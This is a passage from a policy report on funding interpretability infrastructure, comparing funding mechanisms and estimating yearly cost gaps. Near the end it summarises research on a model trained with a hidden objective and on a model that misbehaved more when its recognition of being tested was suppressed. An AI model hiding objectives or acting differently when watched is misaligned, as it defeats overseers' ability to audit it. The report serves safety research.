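The team also has to find the $8 million before it earns anything. Google could do that easily, and a well-funded start-up probably could, but a university group or a small nonprofit would need a lender or a donor. The team may spend two years on the work, so the buyers' promise has to be credible. An agency that depends on Congress for each year's budget would have to set the money aside at the start.

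### The pneumococcal vaccine

The best-known advance market commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to get these vaccines to children in poor countries. Manufacturers received $7 a dose for some of their early supply and in return agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose for the rest over ten years. GSK and Pfizer signed the first supply agreements in 2010. The Serum Institute of India followed a decade later with a cheaper vaccine.

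The vaccines have since reached well over 100 million children, but people disagree about how much of this the commitment caused. The first two vaccines were already in late development when the donors made their promise. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières argued that much of the money subsidised two rich companies for products they would have made anyway. Supporters reply that the aim was to get factories built and lower prices for poor countries, which the companies had little reason to do on their own.

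The donors could pay for the vaccine by the dose because each child needs new doses, and they paid only for what countries ordered. Anyone can copy a published interpretability suite, so its buyers would have to pay a lump sum and would have less evidence that people wanted it. They could hold some money back for upkeep, much as the vaccine makers had to keep supplying doses at a low price. For example, they could split the $20 million into $14 million on release and $2 million a year for three years, with each yearly payment made only if the suite still worked with current software.

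The vaccine donors could also set a precise test. A vaccine had to cover the strains behind at least 60% of serious pneumococcal disease in the region, including three named strains, and meet the World Health Organization's quality standards. A laboratory can check which strains a vaccine covers, but nobody can yet check how well a tool explains a model in the same way.

### What would the contract measure?

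The Federation of American Scientists concedes that ranking companies' interpretability efforts is "currently challenging" and that standard measures may be premature. It suggests that companies could disclose how they use interpretability before releasing a model, but doubts that this would be enough for a ranking.

Fidelity is the easiest thing to measure. It is how often the model's top prediction stays the same when transcoders replace parts of the model. The cross-layer transcoders that Barez and colleagues describe reached only about 50%, so a contract could require 90%. But a team can raise the score by letting more features be active at once, which makes each explanation harder to follow. The contract could also cap the number of active features, but those features might still mean nothing to a person.

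Another possible test is the quality of the feature descriptions, measured by how well a second language model can use them to predict when each feature will respond. But teams could then favour features that are easy to describe, such as those for single words or punctuation, and neglect the ones safety researchers care about.

A more useful test would be to plant a fault in a model and see whether people with the tool find it more often than people without it. This is close to what a buyer wants, and Schmidt Sciences already asks its grantees for a similar comparison. But it is slow and expensive, because each round needs a new faulty model and testers who haven't seen it before. A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that arose by itself during training.

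Interpretability researchers could improve these tests, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests giving the job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This work would itself need a grant, because anyone could use the tests for free. Until better tests exist, an advance market commitment could still pay for something narrow, such as transcoders for every layer of a named model, with a set minimum fidelity and maximum number of active features. The buyers would not know how much the transcoders would help anyone understand the model, or whether researchers would still use transcoders by the time they were ready.

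### Government as a customer

A government agency can also be the first buyer of an interpretability platform. The first contract gives a new company income and a customer it can mention to other buyers. Goodfire could probably sell its platform this way, but a licence for one agency wouldn't help the university group studying Llama 3.1 405B. An agency that wanted wider benefits could pay extra for an open release, or buy time on a shared host. If it paid $1 million a year for part of a host's capacity, that would cover between 40% and 100% of the host's costs, by the estimates above. NDIF's terms don't cover this kind of use, so it would have to change them first.

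The Federation of American Scientists also recommends research agreements in which government experts attack an AI system that the government uses for important work, and interpretability researchers then try to explain and repair the weaknesses. Such a contract avoids much of the measurement problem. Finding out why one system leaks secret documents doesn't require a general measure of interpretability, and the experts can repeat the attack to test the repair. But an agency may classify the findings.

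A procurement preference is harder to write. The Federation of American Scientists proposes treating ignorance of a system's inner workings as a cost when agencies compare bids. Suppose one vendor offers an opaque system for $10 million and another offers a more interpretable one for $10.5 million. If the agency adds 10% to the first bid for unknown faults and 2% to the second, the totals are $11 million and about $10.7 million, and the more interpretable system wins. If it adds only 5% to the first, that total is $10.5 million and the opaque system wins. No evidence today supports choosing 10% over 5%, so a losing vendor could reasonably complain.

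The extra $0.5 million also goes to the vendor, which can spend it on anything. A preference might lead developers to do more interpretability research on their own products, or to produce convincing explanations for the people who score bids. It is unlikely to fund a public tool unless bids earn extra points for published tools.

### A consortium on the model of SEMATECH

In 1987, fourteen American chipmakers that were losing customers to Japanese competitors formed a research consortium called SEMATECH. Each paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The Department of Defense added about $100 million a year, roughly as much as the members combined, and federal support ended in 1996.

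SEMATECH's members had planned to develop manufacturing methods together, but they didn't want to show each other their own methods. SEMATECH therefore put more of its effort into helping the equipment suppliers they all used.

American chipmakers regained market share in the early 1990s, but it isn't clear that SEMATECH was the reason. Some American companies outside the consortium also did well, and three of the fourteen members left. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that members had cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year. The companies may have stopped duplicating each other's work, which was one of the consortium's aims, or the government may have been paying for research they would have done anyway.

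Matching funds make it much harder for a few free-riders to stop a project. In the earlier example, five developers would each gain $10 million from a tool that costs $30 million, but the project would collapse if two of them refused to pay. If the government pays half, the developers have to raise only $15 million.

| Developers that pay | Each pays without matching | Each pays with matching | Worth it with matching? |
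|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $6 million | $3 million | Yes |
| 4 | $7.5 million | $3.75 million | Yes |
| 3 | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |
| 2 | $15 million | $7.5 million | Yes |
| 1 | $30 million | $15 million | No |

With matching funds, two developers' contributions are enough to build the tool, even if the other three pay nothing. Those three would still get it for free if the government required an open release. Restricting the tool to consortium members would give them a reason to join, but it would shut out universities that can't pay, unless the consortium charged only companies.

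AI developers share fewer needs than chipmakers did, because an SAE for one company's closed model is useless for another's. But they do need much of the same software, such as programs that train transcoders cheaply or read activations from a model spread over many GPUs without slowing it down. A consortium could develop and test these programs on open-weight models and publish the tools it trained along the way. Each member could then apply the programs to its own models in private, without having to reveal their architecture.

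Watney similarly proposed in 2023 that NSF bring companies and philanthropies together to pay for public goods. OpenAI had just started a $1 million grant programme for cyber defence, which he called "orders of magnitude too small" to shape research. The UK's Alignment Project has since shown that competing developers will pay into one fund, although its members don't have to agree on a common tool.

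### A levy on training

A levy would require developers to pay, whereas a consortium lets them choose whether to contribute. The amount raised would depend mostly on whether the levy applied to individual training runs or to a company's total spending on research compute.

| What the levy applies to | Amount | Raised at 0.1% | Raised at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's final run | $490 million | $0.49 million | $4.9 million |
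| OpenAI's research compute, 2025 (projected) | $9 billion | $9 million | $90 million |
| Anthropic's training, research and internal use, first half of 2026, doubled | at least $11.9 billion | at least $11.9 million | at least $119 million |

A 0.1% charge on the cost of Grok 4's training run would cover about a year of GPUs for one copy of Llama 3.1 405B, but not the engineers. The same charge on OpenAI's spending on research compute would raise as much in one year as NSF's entire four-year grant for NDIF.

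A levy on final training runs would be easy to avoid. A company could call part of the run an experiment, or train a model in stages and report each stage as a separate project. It could also rent chips from its own subsidiary at a low price. Even honest companies would disagree about the cost. Estimates for Gemini Ultra range from $30 million to $192 million depending on the method, so a 1% levy would charge Google either $0.3 million or $1.9 million.

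Setting a levy's threshold in computation instead of dollars would help with changing prices. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original training run. A levy could copy this rule so that companies couldn't avoid the levy by splitting a run into stages. By Denain and Wu's formula, 10²⁶ operations cost about $225 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. A levy that started at this threshold would not cover Llama 3.1 405B, which took less than half as much computation.

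A levy on yearly research compute would also cover the experiments, but companies would have to separate research from serving customers. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it does this, so an inspector would have to trust its figures or audit them. A lower rate on all compute would make the separation unnecessary, but companies would also pay for the compute they use to answer customers' questions, which has little to do with training. At 0.1%, Anthropic would owe $18.8 million for the first nine months of 2026.

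Developers could also move training to a country without the levy. A 0.1% levy would hardly justify moving, since it is tiny compared with the 35% rise in H100 rental prices over roughly the first nine months of 2026. But at 1%, a company with $9 billion of research compute would pay $90 million a year, which might make moving some of the work worthwhile.

The levy would unfairly make companies that release open-weight models pay the same rate as those that keep everything closed. Outside interpretability research depends on open-weight models, so a sensible levy would give their developers a discount, and perhaps a further one for publishing tools. Each discount would add another possible dispute between companies and the collector.

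Deciding who spends the money may be as difficult as collecting it. If the money goes into the general budget, interpretability has to compete with everything else the government funds. Developers who control a dedicated fund might choose research that helps their products, while a government agency could change the fund's direction after an election. An independent board with fixed terms would be safer, particularly if it had to spend part of the money on hosting and maintenance.

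Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, raise the same problem with the older example of lighthouses, which once depended on "light dues" paid by the owners of ships that used the light. They think the economics of AI models could end up looking similar, and that access to AI would then depend on who collected the dues. They are writing about AI models in general, not about a fund for safety research.

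Other proposals come closer to a safety levy. In 2023, a group of researchers that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of OpenAI's spending on research compute alone would have been $3 billion in 2025, more than thirty times what a 1% levy would raise. But the companies would spend the money themselves and decide what counted as safety and which results to publish. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue from using AI models. That would be a real levy, but he proposed it to help people who might lose their jobs to AI.

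### Do audit rules create demand?

If the law required auditors to inspect a model's internals, developers would have to pay for tools and access whether or not they saw a commercial benefit. Three recent sets of rules on outside audits do not require such inspections.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, it applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor to check that they comply with it.

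The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the audit clause doesn't mention activations or inspecting a model's internals. An auditor might still need to inspect them if a developer had promised in its framework to check each model for deception with interpretability tools. Otherwise the auditor would have to rely on the results the developer reports. The law therefore gives developers a small reason to leave such promises out. A developer may also insist that the auditor work on its premises and take no copies, so any tools the auditor built there might stay there.

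The Illinois General Assembly also barred auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. Goodfire is one of the few companies that could inspect a frontier model's internals. OpenAI could presumably hire it for the yearly audit, but Anthropic couldn't as long as it owns part of Goodfire.

California's AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before carrying out a covered audit, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. "Internal" here refers to the company's procedures, not the model's computations.

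California doesn't require anyone to commission an audit. California State Assembly staff noted that an early version of AB 1405 neither mandated audits nor prescribed how to do them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports the same about the final law and its companion, SB 813, which lets the state certify a higher tier of auditors. A company might still pay for an audit because having one could reduce its liability if its AI causes harm. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing certified auditors inside frontier AI companies. That could eventually lead to auditors getting access to model internals, but the order is far from requiring it.

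Supporters and opponents have argued about other matters. The bill's author told CBS News that companies shouldn't assess themselves (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was writing its own rules while national and international standards were still developing.

The voluntary White House accord commits its six signatories to internal controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The long passages in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* cover monitoring models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, but don't mention the models' internals. A company could use interpretability for this monitoring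 or rely entirely on testing outputs. The accord also lets each company choose its auditor and method, as Business Standard reports in *US AI accord*.

The Illinois and California requirements and the companies' accord could still create demand for interpretability tools later, through technical standards. Illinois developers have to explain how their frameworks take account of national and international standards. California's auditors have to describe their procedures with reference to bodies such as NIST, and the companies in the accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If NIST published a credible test for interpretability tools, auditors could start asking for it without a new law. The lack of such a test also holds back advance market commitments and procurement preferences, so a modest grant to develop one might do more than a large prize.

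Even then, the demand might be mostly for private services. An auditor that builds a good tool for Claude has a strong incentive to keep it private for use in later audits. Legislators who want shared infrastructure would have to require it directly, for example by making developers give approved auditors a common interface for reading activations. Several auditors could then use the same software, and a university group might one day get supervised access through the interface.

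### Which mechanism suits which layer?

| Layer | Best fit | Second choice | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted open-weight models | Levy | Agencies that buy hosting time | Prize |
| Trained tools | Advance market commitment with a narrow test | Tax credit that depends on release | Procurement preference |
| Software libraries | Levy | Matched consortium | Advance market commitment |
| Databases and interfaces | Levy | Matched consortium | Prize |
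| Access to closed models | Audit rule with a common interface | Matched consortium | Tax credit |

Hosts, libraries and databases need money every year, so a levy suits them best. A consortium is the second-best option for libraries because developers use the same software and would notice if it stopped working. A host that serves university researchers is less useful to developers, who have plenty of GPUs. Trained tools are one-off products, so payment on delivery can work, especially for a supplier as rich as Google.

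If speed matters more than fit, a consortium ranks above a levy. A levy needs a new law and would face opposition from some of the richest companies in the world. A consortium could begin with two willing developers and an agency that already has the money, and the companies in the White House accord are already due to meet regularly.

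## The gap between the money needed and the money available

Keeping the present interpretability tools running costs an estimated $1.6 million to $6.9 million a year. Existing funding may cover this until NDIF's grant ends in April 2028. Extending the tools to every major new open-weight model would cost another $6 million to $47 million a year, and almost none of that is funded. Comparable tools for closed frontier models would cost $5 million to $126 million a year and would also require the developers' agreement.

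These figures are rough sums of the unit costs above. Published estimates cover AI safety as a whole or count researchers, and none appears to include a figure for the cost of shared interpretability infrastructure.

### What others have estimated

*AI safety funder bulletin*, the broadest recent count, lists eleven funders. Its figures add up to about $550 million given in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. The bulletin uses different methods for different funders. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure comes from grants listed on its website, while the $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, is double the increase in its published total over the first half of 2026. The totals count some money twice because funders give to each other. The bulletin does not show how much of any funder's money goes to interpretability.

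An older estimate also tried to include AI companies. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, values a company's safety team as

yearly contribution = team size × median salary × 2

The factor of two covers computing, offices and other costs. It is a compromise between the ratios of total expenses to wages at two nonprofits, which were 1.6 and 3.3. For four companies, the method gave $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. This estimate is probably far too low for 2026, because the method assumed safety teams of 5 to 40 people.

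The same formula gives a rough ceiling of $100 million a year for interpretability, using Goodfire's guess of at most 150 interpretability researchers and OpenAI's level of pay. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) has a narrower count of 30 to 60 full-time researchers in "pragmatic interpretability", which applies simple tools to specific safety problems. Arb Research, which produced it, spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Neither headcount is a good measure of work on infrastructure, because a researcher may use shared tools every day without spending any time maintaining them.

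Estimates of how much money is needed are even scarcer. The Federation of American Scientists and DARPA both argue for public funding, but neither gives an amount.

### Keeping the present tools running

The first goal is to maintain what researchers already use. This means NDIF, with one copy of Llama 3.1 405B and a second server for smaller models; the software libraries NNsight, TransformerLens and SAELens; and Neuronpedia.

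Together they need 28 to 32 H100s, which would cost $0.7 million to $1.3 million a year to rent. They also need six to seventeen engineers, who would cost $0.9 million to $5.6 million. The higher figure assumes OpenAI's level of pay. At $150,000 each, seventeen engineers would cost $2.6 million, and the whole goal would cost at most $3.8 million.

### Covering new open-weight models

The second goal is to host each major open-weight model for a year and have a suite of SAEs ready within three months of its release. Which models count as major is a matter of judgement. Arb Research's review covers open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Mistral, among others, and some of these developers release more than one important model a year. Four to eight models a year seems reasonable, excluding Gemma because Google already builds tools for it.

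The suites may be cheaper than the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B suggests. The size of an SAE depends on the length of the activations, not on the model's total parameter count. Many large open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only some of the parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, but only 61 layers and activations 7,168 numbers long, compared with 126 layers and 16,384 numbers for the Llama model.

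Five SAEs at each of three sites per layer, with 131,072 features each and 8 billion training tokens, would take

61 × 3 × 5 × 6 × (2 × 7,168 × 131,072) × 8 billion ≈ 8.2 × 10²² FLOP

That is about a fifth of the computation for the Llama suite.

| Cost per model | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | $0.13 million | $0.83 million |
| Storing 42 petabytes of activations | $0.21 million | $2.5 million |
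| Staff | $0.3 million | $1.3 million |
| GPUs to host the model for a year | $0.77 million | $1.26 million |
| Total | $1.4 million | $5.9 million |

The high compute figure assumes twice as many features, in line with the longer activations. The hosting figure uses the earlier estimate for a model with 1 trillion parameters. Labelling the features of one version of each SAE would add less than $0.2 million.

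Four models at the low price would cost $5.6 million a year, and eight at the high price would cost $47 million. A model built like Llama 3.1 405B could raise the total, since its suite alone might cost $22 million.

If a suite takes two to four person-years, meeting the three-month deadline takes eight to sixteen people working at once. Google took nine months to publish its suite for Gemma 3, even though it had the model before anyone else. Arb Research says that Chinese companies release the weights as soon as they finish training, so outsiders would get no head start on most Chinese models.

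### Giving outsiders tools for closed models

The third goal is to let outside researchers study closed frontier models with similar tools. Suppose three to five developers each open one model a year to approved researchers. Each model would need its own suite, its own GPUs and two to five engineers, because developers are unlikely to put their parameters on a shared machine.

The shapes of these models are secret. If they resemble DeepSeek-V3, suites for three of them would cost about $5 million a year. If each suite is as expensive as the high estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, suites for five would cost $126 million. Neither figure includes the cost of protecting the parameters from theft, which nobody seems to have estimated.

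A developer might be able to do this for much less. It has the GPUs, probably pays less for storage than a cloud customer, and may already have trained SAEs for its own use.

### Money that already reaches the tools

A project can often spend less in a year than a large announcement suggests. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in 2025, but over five months and across all technical safety research. Bruch (2026) reports a $35 million award for the operations centre of the National AI Research Resource, but this is $7 million a year for a service open to every field, so none of it counts here. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, the FTX Future Fund had made an estimated $32 million in AI safety grants by August 2022, but FTX went bankrupt that November and recipients had to return many of the later donations.

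NDIF's grant averages $2.25 million a year over four years if NSF pays all of it, or $1.55 million if NSF pays only what HigherGov lists as committed by August 2025. Academic users pay NDIF nothing, according to Granted AI, a website that lists grants.

| Money or support | Counted per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NSF grant for NDIF | $1.55–2.25 million | Committed or announced total, over four years |
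| GPUs lent to NDIF | $0.4–0.9 million | Rental value of the GPUs in the first goal |
| Neuronpedia | $0.13–0.5 million | One known recommendation, or twice Lin's 2024 budget |
| TransformerLens | $0–0.06 million | No known funder in 2026, or Meyer's 2025 rate |
| SAE suites for models other than Gemma | $0–3 million | None, or two AI Forge awards at the first-round maximum |
| Shared tools for closed models | $0 | The embedded assessments pay for private work |

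The figures for Neuronpedia and new suites are partly guesses. The count leaves out Goodfire's investment, the Alignment Project and grants for David Bau's own research. Some of that money may lead to useful shared tools, but nobody has promised it for that purpose.

### The gap for each goal

The gap is the yearly cost minus the money already available. Its low end is the lowest cost estimate minus the highest funding estimate, and its high end is the highest cost estimate minus the lowest funding estimate.

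| Goal | Needed per year | Available | Gap | What moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep present tools running | $1.6–6.9 million | $2.1–3.8 million | $0–4.8 million | Engineers' pay |
| Cover major open-weight models | $5.6–47 million | $0–3 million | $2.6–47 million | Storage |
| Open closed models to outsiders | $5–126 million | About $0 | $5–126 million | The models' shape |

The total for the first goal doesn't show that most of the money goes to NDIF, which can't simply pass it on to Neuronpedia or TransformerLens. Even at the lowest prices, Neuronpedia, TransformerLens and SAELens could be short by $0.4 million a year while NDIF has money to spare. If nobody replaces NDIF's grant and its borrowed GPUs in 2028, the gap for the first goal will grow to between $1 million and $6.7 million.

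For the second goal, using the high storage estimate instead of the low one adds about $9 million a year for four models, while doubling the number of models adds less than $6 million. But a team could avoid most of the storage cost by running the model again for each SAE site instead of saving all the activations. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so one run over 8 billion tokens costs roughly $900 to $3,000. All 183 runs would cost at most $0.55 million, compared with up to $2.5 million for storage. For eight models, this would cut nearly $16 million from the high estimate.

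The third estimate will stay very wide until a developer reveals more about its models or prices the work itself.

### How large is the gap for an AI developer?

| Goal | Share of Grok 4's final run ($490 million) | Share of OpenAI's 2025 research compute ($9 billion, projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep present tools running | 0–1% | 0–0.05% |
| Cover major open-weight models | 0.5–10% | 0.03–0.5% |
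| Open closed models to outsiders | 1–26% | 0.06–1.4% |

Even the highest estimates for all three gaps add up to $178 million a year. That is about 2% of what OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2025, and more than a third of the cost of Grok 4's final training run. Several large developers could easily split this amount, though it would be a noticeable expense for a small one.

Foundations could also afford the first two goals. The gaps for these goals total at most $52 million a year, less than 3% of the giving that *AI safety funder bulletin* expects in 2026. But donors could fund many other AI safety projects, some of which may be more valuable.

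### Are people and access scarcer than money?

For closed models, access has to come before funding. A foundation with $126 million to spend could still have no activations from GPT-6 Astra.

Staffing may be a tighter limit than money for the second goal. Four to eight suites a year, at two to four person-years each, would take 8 to 32 full-time people, a large share of a field that may have had fewer than 150 full-time researchers in 2025. The work would also compete for staff with the rest of AI safety. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) finds that technical safety organisations have the most staff on topics such as alignment, jailbreaks and robustness. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone working on safety at the leading AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

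However, much of the work on a suite is moving data, running training jobs and fixing failures. Good engineers from other fields can learn to do this, so a suite doesn't need 32 people with new ideas about interpretability. The fourth suite should also take less work than the first if the team reuses its software.

The shortage argument is weakest for the first goal, because Neuronpedia and TransformerLens both had capable people who needed steady pay.

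Funders may also be short of staff. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that 70 people at Coefficient Giving work on AI safety grants, or one for every $14 million it is expected to grant in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has two people to distribute an estimated $250 million, or $125 million each. Grant officers responsible for that much money have little time to assess a $60,000 request from a library maintainer.

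Average grant sizes fit this explanation. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants averaged about $1.8 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's about $390,000, and Manifund's about $26,000. Small funders therefore matter a lot for maintenance, but one of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, was looking for new leaders in April 2026 and warned that funding might be delayed. It had helped pay for Neuronpedia. A large funder could still support maintenance by giving one organisation a few million dollars to divide among hosts, libraries and databases.

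### Could cheaper methods shrink the need?

The cost of SAE suites is the part of the estimate most likely to shrink. Google DeepMind says in its technical paper on Gemma Scope 2 that comprehensive suites remain costly compared with probes and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour).

A linear probe for Llama 3.1 405B has about 16,384 weights, one for each number in the activations, while an SAE with 131,072 features has about 4.3 billion. The university group's truth direction is simpler still, because it doesn't need training. Probes and SAEs aren't quite interchangeable, because a probe needs examples of the concept, whereas an SAE can reveal features that nobody thought to look for.

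If researchers stopped using SAEs, the second goal would need only hosted models, which would cost $3 million to $10 million a year. The third would need GPUs and engineers, which would cost $3 million to $15 million. The first would hardly change, because researchers would still need activations.

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a page of Arb Research's 2025 review, lists 44 papers on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes SAEs, and 11 on detecting lies and deception. Publication counts depend on how easy a method is to study as well as how useful it is, and Google's free suites made SAEs much easier to study.

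AI systems could also do some of the work, such as drafting adapters for TransformerLens. If automation halved the number of engineers needed for the first goal, it would save $0.5 million to $2.8 million a year. But automation could increase demand for GPUs, because one researcher with several AI agents can run many more experiments. Meeting that demand with a second copy of Llama 3.1 405B would cost $0.4 million to $0.6 million a year, so automation would probably still reduce the total cost.

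DARPA's 2026 research agenda says that interpretability methods don't currently scale, and warns that automating explanations could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives". People would then trust a system because its explanation sounded good. The money automation saves on labelling and analysis would therefore have to pay for more checking.

### Is interpretability worth more money?

The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that interpretability has sceptics and cites a 2025 essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that years of work on individual neurons and circuits have produced little practical insight. They compare AI models to complex systems such as the weather, which people can't explain by tracking every molecule. A large model may have no explanation that is both accurate and short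 enough for a person to understand.

Google DeepMind's own experiments gave critics better evidence. In March 2025, its interpretability team reported that simple linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests almost perfectly, even for kinds of request missing from the training data. Classifiers built from SAE features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. The team then made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

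The experiment was a fair test of a job that safety teams care about, but it favoured probes because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. SAEs should do better when nobody knows what is wrong with a model, though the experiment didn't test that.

Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. Its technical paper says the team is now less excited about new SAE designs and more interested in using existing ones to debug strange behaviour. The paper also says researchers have no agreed way to measure an SAE's quality, and lists comparisons with simple baselines as an open problem. It would be odd for a funder to spend $47 million a year on suites before researchers have done more of those comparisons.

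Supporters of the work can cite an Anthropic experiment, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but weaker evidence for SAEs, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

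Developers have also used interpretability in safety assessments. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to the model's recognition that it was being tested. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This result didn't stop the release, but an assessment based only on the model's answers would have missed it.

OpenAI's 2026 agreement with Goodfire shows that the company thinks the methods are worth trying on its most capable models, but it does not yet show that they work. In its agenda from the same year, DARPA describes promising work on causes as "academic proofs-of-concept" and says that many current methods find only correlations.

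The Federation of American Scientists cites AI companies' projections that reliably understanding a model's internals could take 5 to 10 years. It also cites forecasts, made in 2025, that human-level systems could arrive as early as 2027. Supporters of interpretability research take this as a reason to spend more now. A sceptic could reply that the research may arrive too late to be worth funding, and that the money should go to testing, monitoring and containment instead.

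Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism applies mostly to attempts to explain models from their smallest parts. They prefer to study broad patterns of activity across a model, which also requires access to activations, so someone who agrees with them could still support NDIF and NNsight without paying for new SAEs.

The comparisons that Schmidt Sciences requires in its interpretability pilot should provide some of the missing evidence on trained tools. But the pilot's projects last at least a year, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* (2026), so the first full results are unlikely before the second half of 2027, only months before NDIF's grant ends.
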